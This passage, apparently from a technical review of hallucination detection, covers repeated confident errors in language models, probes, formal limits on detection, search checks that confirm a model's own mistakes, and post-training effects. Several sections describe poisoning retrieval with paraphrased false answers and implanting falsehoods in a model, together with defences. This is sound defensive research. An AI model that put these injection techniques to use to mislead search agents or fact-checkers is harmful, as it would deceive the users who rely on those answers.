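| A guess about a fact the model never learned | Weak, even if the answer repeats | Good, if its training labels include such guesses |
| Different mistakes in different documents | Spread over several answers | Fair |
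| A myth that conflicts with other learned facts | Strong, with evidence against it elsewhere | Possible in principle, but hard |
| One misprint that every source copies | As strong as for a true fact | No better than the base rate |

### What labelled errors add

The table of 1,000 answers is based on the assumption that the detector has learned that weakly supported answers are usually wrong. The detector can't learn this from the model's weights alone. Someone has to check a set of answers against the facts and label them, so that the detector can learn from the labels.

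Slocum and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on labeled claims could detect falsehoods implanted in a model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 ordinary facts to the set, and tested the probe on each claim after training it on the other 59. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, which a standard truth probe might have accepted. It missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier recent events. One of the false claims about later events was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, which nothing in the model's original training data contradicted.

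Some of the probe's success may come from how the model was taught the falsehoods. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have used this difference. Falsehoods learned from ordinary web pages would not have it. Detectors trained on any labelled dataset could have a similar problem, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing detectors with naive classifiers that use only features of the training set.

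Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a formal reason why labelled errors matter. They describe a world as a set of true statements and a language model as the set of statements it can produce. The model hallucinates if it can produce a statement outside the true set. A detector has a list of candidate worlds and can check whether a given statement belongs to each one. It then receives true statements one at a time. It succeeds if, after a finite number of steps, its verdict on whether the model hallucinates is right and stays right.

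They prove that this is possible only when the detector could also work out from the true statements which world it is in, and it can't do that for most collections of worlds. True statements can rule out a world that lacks one of them, but never a world that contains all of them and some falsehoods.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only the first *n* are, for some unknown *n*. The model can produce every statement. An adversary shows the detector statements 1 to 5 again and again. If these are the only true ones, the detector must eventually announce a hallucination. As soon as it does, the adversary shows statement 6 and repeats the trick. In the end the adversary shows every statement, so all of them were true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has raised false alarms without end. (Karbasi and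 colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world contains the multiples of some number. That one doesn't work, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world.)

In the second theorem, the detector also receives false statements. If it eventually receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false, it can always succeed. It checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination if it can.

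This detector looks statements up in an answer key, so the proof doesn't show that a probe trained on a few thousand labelled errors will recognise a new one, which is what an operator needs. The detector's verdict also applies to the model as a whole rather than to a particular answer, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether detection is still possible if some labels are wrong. Based on their experiments, Cheang and colleagues recommend that detectors combine internal states with fact-checking or retrieval.

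Wrong labels are a particular problem for detecting false beliefs, because annotators may share the belief. If they think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will label the claim true, and training will reward a detector for accepting it. Christiano and colleagues point out the same problem with the reporter. Whenever a human makes a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator fits the answers better than the direct translator does, because it copies the mistake.

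## When the evidence repeats the model's error

Outside evidence can expose a model's error only if it differs from what the model learned. Language models and search engines draw on much of the same web, so a search for evidence may return the same false claim the model learned. The result is *false confirmation*, where a system retrieves evidence and wrongly reports that it supports the answer.

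A web page stays the same however sure the model is, but it can still contain the model's error, either because the model learned the error from the web or because a language model wrote the page. A search query that contains the false claim also tends to return pages that repeat it, and a judging model may reject a correct page because it conflicts with what that model learned in training.

### Misconceptions already on the web

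*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Google's AI-generated search answers have advised users to "eat rocks" for nutrients and to glue cheese onto pizza. Both pieces of advice began as jokes online. Most readers would recognize them as jokes, but many false claims on the web look like ordinary facts.

For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected the ten pages that Google ranked highest for each of 1,000 questions. A language model compared them with reference answers and judged only 51.7% of the pages correct. The rest weren't necessarily false, since a page can fail to answer the question, but a high ranking by itself is weak evidence that a page is correct.

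An obscure mistake may be harder to catch by searching than a famous myth. A search for whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will find many pages that debunk the myth. But few pages, if any, will correct a minor poet's wrong birth year, so if every website copies one misprint, the search will return several pages that repeat the model's error.

### Pages written by language models

Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* describes a test of nearly half a million pages. A detector found signs of AI writing on about 10% of pages sampled in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch.

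The share of AI-generated pages among those that AI search tools cite is more relevant, and estimates vary widely. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources they cited were AI-generated. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, estimated that 38.9% of ChatGPT's sources were AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions were about the best product, place or person of some kind, a topic that attracts marketing pages. On their more general questions, the figures were 20.6% and 27.5%. Both researchers work at Graphite, a marketing firm. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports Graphite's October 2025 estimate that people wrote 82% of the articles appearing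 on ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Detectors also make mistakes. Pew Research Center compared two of them and found that they agreed on 96% of pages, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61. This means that, if the two flagged similar numbers of pages, they agreed on only about half of the pages that either flagged. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than a verdict on any one page.

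AI-written pages can be accurate. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote 20 new articles for each question by combining some of the ten original pages. When these articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 70% because the new articles were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%). But the top ten were now mostly rewrites of the same few pages, so agreement among the results added little evidence.

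When the researchers had the model insert false details instead, the resulting articles took 19% of the top ten places with a simple keyword ranker and almost none with a ranker based on a language model. The answering model rarely cited the false articles, and accuracy with the keyword ranker fell only from 68% to 66%.

A model's own answers can also end up among its sources. Druck and Smith gave GPT-5.2 a question with a set of web pages, turned one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with that article and asked again. They repeated this, replacing more of the pages. Before the first replacement, all ten answers named the same things on 3% of the comparison questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. This rose to 23% after one replacement and 88% by the end. The model cited its own articles more often than their share of the pages would predict.

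The experiment suggests how an arbitrary confabulation could become a self-consistent error. One streamer appeared in half of the first answers and later in all of them. If a false detail spread the same way, repeated sampling with search switched on would no longer reveal it. The experiment doesn't show a false fact gaining confirmation, though, because its questions have no single right answer.

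### Queries that contain the error

Many fact-checkers search for the claim itself. The simplest version of the pipeline that Pavlíček and colleagues tested uses the claim as its only query and ranks passages partly by how close they are in meaning to it, which favors passages that repeat a false claim. The judge may not correct for this. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues found that models choosing between conflicting pages rely heavily on relevance to the question and largely ignore signs of quality such as scientific references.

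The wording of a question can also lead a search to evidence that repeats the model's error. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) pairs neutral questions with loaded ones, such as "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" A search for that question will tend to favour pages that assume a Chinese origin, although the precise origin is unclear.

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) traces a false claim about a politician and a hospice fraud settlement through a system that writes imaginary documents and searches for real text like them. The system correctly refuted the claim when the imaginary documents were neutral or slanted against it, but its verdict became "conflicting evidence" when they were slanted in the claim's favour. The top three pieces of evidence were the same in the neutral and favourable versions, so the difference must come from lower-ranked evidence or from a later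 step. The researchers chose this example because the verdicts differed, so it shows that a slanted search can change a verdict but not how often this happens.

### Judges that trust their memory

Finding a correct page doesn't help if the judging model relies more on what it learned in training. Early experiments found very different rates of this. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages that contradicted what they had learned, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

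Models also prefer evidence that fits what they have already learned, according to a 2024 study by Su and colleagues that *MillStone* (2025) summarises. If a search returns one correct page and one wrong page, a judge that has learned the same error as the wrong page will tend to favour it. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found a related effect in multilingual models, which can disregard correct evidence in one language when the question is in another language in which they remember the wrong answer.

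Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen judges on the simple task of grading an answer against a reference. They then replaced the reference with a different answer, so that a judge following instructions would accept only answers that matched the new one. On SciQ science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The plausible replacements are closer to a real dispute, such as whether the answer is hydrogen or hydrogen chloride.

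In these tests the judge's memory was usually right and the reference wrong, the reverse of the case that matters for detection. But the same tendency to favor memory over the reference would lead a judge that had learned "hydrogen" to reject a handbook entry of "hydrogen chloride". The researchers also tried references that matched the judge's own mistaken answer, and the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that the conflict with memory caused the drop, not the unfamiliar instructions.

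In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that a judge had cited and asked for its verdict again. Judges often kept the verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all. Some of these unchanged verdicts may not have been mistakes, because annotators don't mark every relevant sentence and the remaining ones may still have supported the claim.

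Newer judges seem less prone to this problem. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the random SciQ test, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 without reasoning. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may instead be worse judges, citing GPT-5.2's steep decline on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. But that decline came when the context contradicted what the model knew. A model that accepts false context is less likely to overrule a correct page, though more likely to be misled by a wrong one.

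### A simple model of recall

Let *c* be the share of confident errors for which the evidence confirms the error, and *u* the share for which the checker has no usable evidence. If a checker flags an answer only when the evidence contradicts it, its recall on confident errors is

$$R = 1 - c - u$$

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, the pages a search returns are wrong on 200 of them (2%), and *u* is 0.10. If the model's errors are independent of the errors on the web, the pages will confirm at most about 2% of its confident errors, so recall is 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.88.

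Now suppose the model learned from the same pages and confidently repeats the false answer on 180 of those 200 questions. It is also confidently wrong on 294 of the other 9,800 (3%). The pages confirm 180 of its 474 confident errors, so *c* is 0.38 and recall falls to 0.52. The pages are right on 98% of questions in both cases, so an operator who measured only their overall accuracy wouldn't notice the difference.

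In practice, *u* also covers errors the judge makes when it has the evidence but fails to use it. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues described earlier, the judge had complete evidence for 33 of the 34 claims that the system wrongly labelled as lacking it.

The design of *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) could separate failures of search from failures of the judge. Its agents search unaided, search with the right page placed at the top of the first results, or receive a passage directly, and some start with a wrong hint. An error that persists in unaided search but not when the right page is placed in the results points to a failure of search, while one that persists even when the agent receives a decisive passage points to the judge. Running this test on self-consistent errors would show how much of the loss comes from each.

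### Why counting agreeing pages misleads

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that a typical page gives the right one 80% of the time. One page then makes its answer four times as likely as the alternative. If eight independent pages agree, their answer is 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as likely. If seven of those pages copied the other one, their answer is only four times as likely.

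*EchoSpec* tested how models respond to copies of a false answer (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). The models were *search agents*, which decide what to search for and when to stop. They answered 1,114 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Yang, Zeng and Li added up to eight paraphrases of a false answer, or *echoes*, to the collection of 21 million passages and kept the page with the right answer.

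Eight echoes of a false answer overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that the agents had got right without them. The questions were hard, and the four agents in the most detailed comparison answered only 17% to 26% correctly without echoes. Eight echoes of the true answer, with otherwise identical text, raised their accuracy to 48% to 57%. The agents often followed the repeated answer, whether it was true or false.

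Echoes misled the agents partly by crowding the right page out of the top search results, since the agents stopped searching once they had an answer. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without echoes, it retrieved the right page 53% of the time with one echo and 20% with eight. With eight echoes, it switched to the false answer 31% of the time when it had retrieved the right page and 70% when it hadn't. If it had still retrieved the right page 53% of the time, it would have switched about 49% of the time overall instead of 62%. This estimate is rough because the questions on which it still found the page were probably easier.

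Training can also make a model more likely to give a wrong answer when evidence is missing. When the researchers deleted the correct page, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact answers, it declined 3% to 14% of the time.

### Replies and the evidence for them

**Neutral queries.** A checker can leave the suspected error out of its query, as in the earlier example about hydrochloric acid. The hospice fraud example supports this, but it is a single case. EchoSpec, a training method from Yang and colleagues, is stronger evidence for changing how a model searches. It trains an agent to look up the people and things that connect a question to its answer, instead of searching for the answer that the first results suggest. The training also penalises wrong answers, so not all of the gain comes from better queries.

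The table compares it with other defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of previously correct answers that switched to the false claim. The last two cover all questions.

| Defence | Switched, one echo | Switched, eight echoes | Found the right page, eight echoes | Accuracy, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 41.3% | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
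| Provenance gate | 44.9% | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

EchoSpec halves the switching rate with eight echoes, but the agent still misses the right page about three times in four.

A page published before ChatGPT's launch is unlikely to have been written by a chatbot, and Pew's figures suggest that limiting the evidence to such pages would remove many AI-written ones. The limit would also remove evidence about recent events but leave older misconceptions. I found no test of whether it improves verdicts.

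Tracing pages to a common source targets copying directly. The provenance gate in the table merges pages that share a writing template. *Evidence Laundering* (2026), by Ruihua Zhou and colleagues, found that this gate reduced the effect of copies but didn't help against echoes with no shared template. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites a similar result, in which copies with varied wording looked like separate sources and got past near-duplicate filters. TrustRAG groups similar passages and discards suspicious groups. It does well against eight echoes but much less well against one, because a single echo leaves little to group. Such a filter could also discard true pages that agree.

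Primary records, such as a parish register or a chemical handbook, don't depend on the pages that copy them. Switching fell from 70% to 31% when Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the right page, which suggests that original sources help once the agent has them. But agents often stop searching too early. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one plausible false article at the top of the search results caused the accuracy of six frontier models to fall sharply, and the models hardly searched any further although true sources were freely available. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that research agents often accept a direct false answer instead of working through the records that contradict it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), defences applied before and after the research stage reduced the adoption of false conclusions but didn't eliminate it.

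Telling a judge model not to use its memory helps only a little on its own. A stricter prompt cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points in Lee and colleagues' random SciQ test and from 22.0 to 20.2 in the plausible test. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss to 17.8 points in the plausible test but raised it to 66.2 in the random one.

Training appears more promising. Deng and colleagues trained judges on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it. The correct verdict for the example without evidence was "not enough information". On four datasets, these judges relied more on the evidence than judges with standard training did. Another idea is to switch off the attention heads that promote remembered facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads changed roles when the conflict between memory and context changed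 slightly, so switching off a single head may not work reliably.

Keeping a judge from using its memory helps when it has learned the same error as the model it checks and the search finds a correct page. But memory can also protect the judge from false pages, so the ban does harm when the search finds only copies of the error and the judge would have answered correctly from memory.

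## How much of the missed errors each method recovers

An operator who already runs an agreement check wants to know how many of the missed errors a probe, a second model or a search would catch. Published scores rarely show this directly, because researchers select errors differently, compare them with different correct answers and tolerate different numbers of false alarms.

### Choosing the errors

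Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, count a wrong answer as confident when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Tan and colleagues instead required fifteen samples to match the greedy answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, vary the prompt and call an answer persistent if two randomly drawn versions of the prompt give the same answer at least 80% of the time.

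Confident errors and errors that repeat across samples overlap only partly. A four-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a probability of about 0.81 as a whole, so ten samples will often include a different answer. Huang and colleagues resampled Mistral-7B's confident errors ten times at temperature 0.7, and 68.4% came back unchanged in all ten samples. They also describe this figure as the share of samples that repeated the error, which would be a weaker result. The figure was 94% at temperature 0.2 and 44% at temperature 1. A higher temperature hardly helps an agreement check because correct answers start to vary too. The AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.535 at temperature 0.7 to 0.548 at temperature 1.

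Estimates of how many errors repeat vary just as widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled only three answers per question and called a hallucination a *ghost* if at least two answers matched and *flickering* if none did.

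Two of the four models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in the words over many steps. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations of LLaDA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% to 30% of Dream's. When the researchers matched answers by whether each implied the other, instead of by shared words, the range for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama fell to 20% to 56%.

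Some ghosts are repeated refusals rather than confident errors, because Darshan and colleagues count a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contains the correct one. For example, when asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there were several such cathedrals and it couldn't determine the answer. Repeated refusals were rare in LLaDA and Dream (at most 2.2%), the only two models the audit covered.

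A detector's AUROC also depends on which correct answers researchers compare the errors with. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers, 500 of which it repeats in every sample, and a detector measures disagreement between samples. Errors that also repeat in every sample tie with those 500 answers and score below the other 300, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 500/800, or about 0.31. Compared with the 500 repeated answers alone, the same errors give an AUROC of 0.50. Huang and colleagues compare confident errors with equally confident correct answers, while Tan and colleagues and Darshan and colleagues use correct answers in general. For an operator who adds a detector after an agreement check, the relevant comparison is with correct answers that passed the check.

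### Scoring agreement on errors chosen by agreement

Tan and colleagues' test of semantic entropy is circular because it tests a detector of disagreement on errors chosen for agreement. With three samples, the size of the largest group of matching answers, which defines a ghost, also fixes the disagreement score. If all three answers match, the largest group holds all of them and no pair disagrees. If two match, the largest group holds two thirds of them and two of the three pairs disagree. If none match, the largest group holds one third and every pair disagrees.

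Darshan and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00 between the two. On this score, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 for ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors. The researchers treat this gap as describing agreement checks, not as evidence that ghosts are harder to detect by other means.

To get such evidence, they kept the labels fixed and tested two new detection scores, one based on how many words the three full responses shared and the other on how similar the responses were in meaning. Flickering errors were still easier to detect for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.13 to 0.29 AUROC with the first score and 0.08 to 0.26 with the second.

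Both scores still came from the same samples as the labels, so the researchers drew eighteen answers from LLaDA for each of 150 questions, used nine to label the errors and scored the other nine. The gap in word overlap was 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on HotpotQA, but only 0.07 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of widely varying fame.

The strictest test used only how LLaDA and Dream settled on each word during a single answer, including how early they fixed it and how confident they were before that. Detection scores for ghosts were 0.60 to 0.79, so they were detectable, but scores for flickering errors were higher in all six comparisons. The difference was statistically significant for LLaDA on every dataset, but for Dream only on PopQA.

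### Converting AUROC to recall

Many of the published scores on repeated errors are AUROCs. An approximate conversion to recall assumes that the detector's scores follow a normal distribution for errors and another for correct answers, with the same spread and different averages. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\Big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\Big)$$

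For an AUROC of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the first term is 1.14 and the second is 1.88. The difference is −0.74, which gives a recall of 23%.

| AUROC | Recall at 3% false alarms | Recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.70 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.79 | 23% | 44% |
| 0.87 | 39% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 85% |

An AUROC of 0.79 sounds respectable, but at this false-alarm rate the detector misses more than three quarters of the errors.

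A few published results can be used to check the assumption. Darshan and colleagues built a detector for LLaDA that combines features of the question, the agreement between samples and the way each answer forms. Its AUROCs on ghosts were 0.71, 0.69 and 0.88 on the three datasets. From these AUROCs, the formula predicts recalls of 60%, 57% and 87% at a false-alarm rate of 30%. The measured recalls were 58%, 63% and 84%.

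The formula is less accurate at low false-alarm rates. Cheang and colleagues report a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors. From that AUROC, the formula predicts 63% recall at a 4% false-alarm rate, but the probe caught 84% of the errors. Estimates at a 3% false-alarm rate could therefore be off by 20 points or more. They are even less meaningful for semantic entropy, because its ties at zero leave no usable threshold.

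### Confident errors after post-training

Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each pair is a base model and the assistant its developers made from it by *post-training*, which includes instruction tuning. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share, post-trained |
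|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from their counts. Post-training also makes correct answers more confident, so some increase in confident errors was likely. But a confident answer from a post-trained model is three to ten times as likely to be wrong as one from its base model. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be real mistakes.

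The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B makes 924 confident errors rather than 1,768, and its base model makes 92, so the increase is tenfold rather than 35-fold. The chat format also matters more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but removing the chat format from the prompts cut confident errors from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models made 63 and 18, so removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral and 85% of it for LLaMA.

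Their clearest evidence that training itself affects the number of confident errors comes from Tülu 3, an open series with a model released after each training stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. Supervised training on example answers raised this to 258, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, raised it to 621. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 852.

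Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the DPO loss. It pushes the model to widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and this push weakens as the gap grows but never stops, even when the model has learned nothing that favours either answer. They therefore capped the gap, with a lower cap for questions on which the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the figures were 1,591 and 1,630, so the cap matters mainly in long training.

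The cap also made the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers above 0.95, the AUROC of agreement was 0.658 with the cap and 0.508 without it. Diversity-oriented fine-tuning has a similar aim. It trains a model to vary its answers when it is uncertain, so that an agreement check can detect the uncertainty.

### The last few layers

Huang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find where the confidence arises. This method applies a model's output step to an earlier layer to show which token would rank highest if the model stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the top two tokens had almost equal scores through layer 26 of 32. Within the next three layers, the gap between them passed 4, and a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second. The gap grew in nearly the same way for confident errors and confident correct answers, and the researchers conclude that the errors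 give no early warning.

Their own linear probes on Mistral's activations suggest otherwise, reaching an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.81 at layer 31 on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong. The logit lens shows only what the output step can read from a layer, while a probe can use anything in the activations. Converting the AUROCs to recall gives about 16% and 26% at a 3% false alarm rate. It isn't clear where all 2,000 wrong answers came from, since the base model used in this test made only 97 errors in the main experiment.

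The right answer often still ranked high when the question was about a well-known subject. When asked which country the Battle of Waterloo took place in, Qwen3-8B answered France with a probability of 0.989. "Belgium" ranked second at layer 16 but had dropped to eighteenth by the second-to-last layer. Across confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 at the output. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the median was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. A detector that looks for a suppressed alternative would therefore probably do better on well-known subjects.

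### Removing errors without losing correct answers

Huang and colleagues next tested how many confident errors a method could remove while keeping at least 97% of confident correct answers. They used 4,422 questions and four post-trained models, with equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. An error counts as removed if the model declines, expresses doubt or gives the right answer.

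| Method | Mistral-7B: removed / kept | Qwen3-8B: removed / kept | LLaMA-3.1-8B: removed / kept | Tülu 3 8B (DPO): removed / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again, no method | 3.7% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% | 3.2% / 99.7% | 0.5% / 98.8% |
| Prompt that allows "I do not know" | 7.8% / 97.2% | 74.8% / 65.2% | 5.0% / 98.7% | 18.3% / 92.0% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 6.8% / 99.2% | 6.0% / 99.3% | 13.4% / 93.6% | 99.5% / 1.9% |
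| Agreement among five samples | 6.3% / 99.0% | 1.5% / 100% | 5.2% / 99.5% | 4.6% / 98.6% |
| Entropy threshold, tuned | 8.3% / 97.7% | 7.7% / 98.3% | 7.4% / 98.7% | 4.8% / 99.0% |
| Entropy threshold, loose | 42.0% / 83.5% | 28.2% / 88.5% | 60.1% / 67.1% | 65.1% / 53.5% |

The best method that met the 97% requirement removed about 5% to 8% of the errors. These figures overstate what the methods contribute, because asking again without any method removed 3.7% for Mistral and 3.2% for LLaMA. Real traffic also has more confident correct answers than confident errors. With Mistral's 4,133 confident correct answers and 1,366 confident errors, the tuned threshold would remove about 113 errors and lose about 95 correct answers.

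Loose thresholds removed 28% to 65% of the errors, but they are not better detectors. Under the normal assumption, the pairs of figures in the last row correspond to AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.71, about the same as the tuned threshold at its stricter setting. The prompt that allowed Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" did somewhat better, with an equivalent AUROC of 0.77. It removed three quarters of the confident errors but also a third of the correct answers, a loss that might be acceptable in a hospital but would not be in a search engine. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models withdraw many apparently firm errors when the prompt lets them express doubt.

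Among answers with a probability above 0.95, Huang and colleagues found that agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. They also report that agreement caught 95% of Qwen's errors with no false alarms, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.516. The best score they tested was the entropy of the model's final prediction, at 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. Answer probability did nearly as well, at 0.661 and 0.723, because an answer at 0.999 is still more likely to be correct than one at 0.96.

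In a separate test on all confident answers, with correct and wrong ones in their natural proportions, discarding the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. These figures imply that the filter caught about 30% of Mistral's confident errors and 37% of Qwen's, but also discarded about 17% and 14% of their correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also gave Mistral the correct evidence for its confident errors. With it, 866 answers became right and 407, or 32%, stayed wrong. About 11 percentage points of the improvement came from the new prompt format alone. Search could still detect errors that Mistral didn't correct, because a separate judge could compare the original answers with the evidence.

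### Errors that survive a changed prompt

Ganesh and colleagues ran sixteen older models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and varied the order of the examples, the order of the options or the wording. Individual answers changed even though overall accuracy hardly did. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% on the medical questions in Med-HALT, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but changed its answer on 61% of them. Most errors on Med-HALT depended on the prompt, while most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts.

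Ganesh and colleagues then asked whether four simple detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, separate correct from wrong answers or stable from unstable ones. They averaged each score over each group of answers for each model, then tested whether the group averages differed across the sixteen models. Stable and unstable answers differed significantly in eleven of twelve tests, and correct and wrong answers in six of twelve. They conclude that detectors find consistency, not correctness.

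That is somewhat too strong, since half of the tests on correctness succeeded. The failures include all four tests on TruthfulQA, where errors persist and scores that measure uncertainty would be expected to fail. The test also can't show how many individual errors a detector would catch, because it compares averages across models. The multiple-choice format may matter too, since a model can only repeat or switch among the given options.

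### The results side by side

In the table, a dagger (†) marks recall at a 3% false-alarm rate, estimated from AUROC with the formula above. A double dagger (‡) marks results on all errors, including those that an agreement check would catch. These results can't be compared with the other rows.

| Method | Errors tested | Result | Correct answers flagged or lost | Never measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
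| Semantic entropy (Tan and colleagues) | Same answer in all 15 samples | AUROC 0.36–0.54; recall 1–4%† | 3%† | Recall at any threshold |
| Tuned entropy threshold (Huang and colleagues) | Probability of at least 0.95 | 5–8% removed | 1–2% | Errors that also repeat in every sample |
| Prompt that allows "I do not know" (Huang and colleagues) | Probability of at least 0.95 | 5–75% removed | 1–35% | Loss of less confident correct answers |
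| Probe on the model's own activations (Tan and colleagues) | Same answer in all 15 samples | AUROC 0.75–0.86; recall 17–37%† | 3%† | Recall at any threshold; long answers |
| Probe on the last token (Cheang and colleagues) | Associated errors | Recall 43% | 23% | Whether rewording corrects the errors |
| Gradient sensitivity (Liew and colleagues) | Answers that mostly agree | AUROC 0.70–0.78; recall 13–22%† | 3%† | Errors identical in every sample |
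| Cross-examination (Cohen and colleagues) | All wrong claims‡ | Recall 76–84% | 3–15% | Repeated errors alone |
| Probe on a second model, fused with the first (Tan and colleagues) | Same answer in all 15 samples | AUROC 0.81–0.93; recall 26–59%† | 3%† | Recall on errors that both models make |
| Search (EAVer) | All unsupported claims‡ | Recall 58–64% | Not reported | Repeated errors alone |
| Training-data lookup (QuCo-RAG) | All false sentences‡ | Recall 47–52%, or 77–81% with the relation | Not reported | Repeated errors alone |
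| Combined detector for LLaDA (Darshan and colleagues) | Same answer in two of three samples | Recall 58–84% | Up to 30% | Low false-alarm rates; ordinary models |

Only the three rows from Tan and colleagues use the same errors and correct answers. They support a ranking in which a probe on the model's own activations catches perhaps a sixth to a third of the errors that repeat in every sample, and adding a second model raises this to a quarter to three fifths. When the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the estimates fell to 12–23% for the probe alone and 23–40% with the second model. These lower figures are more realistic for an operator whose questions differ from the training set.

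The table leaves out Simhi and colleagues' CM-Score and Kim and colleagues' miss rates for persistent errors because neither has a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Combining detectors

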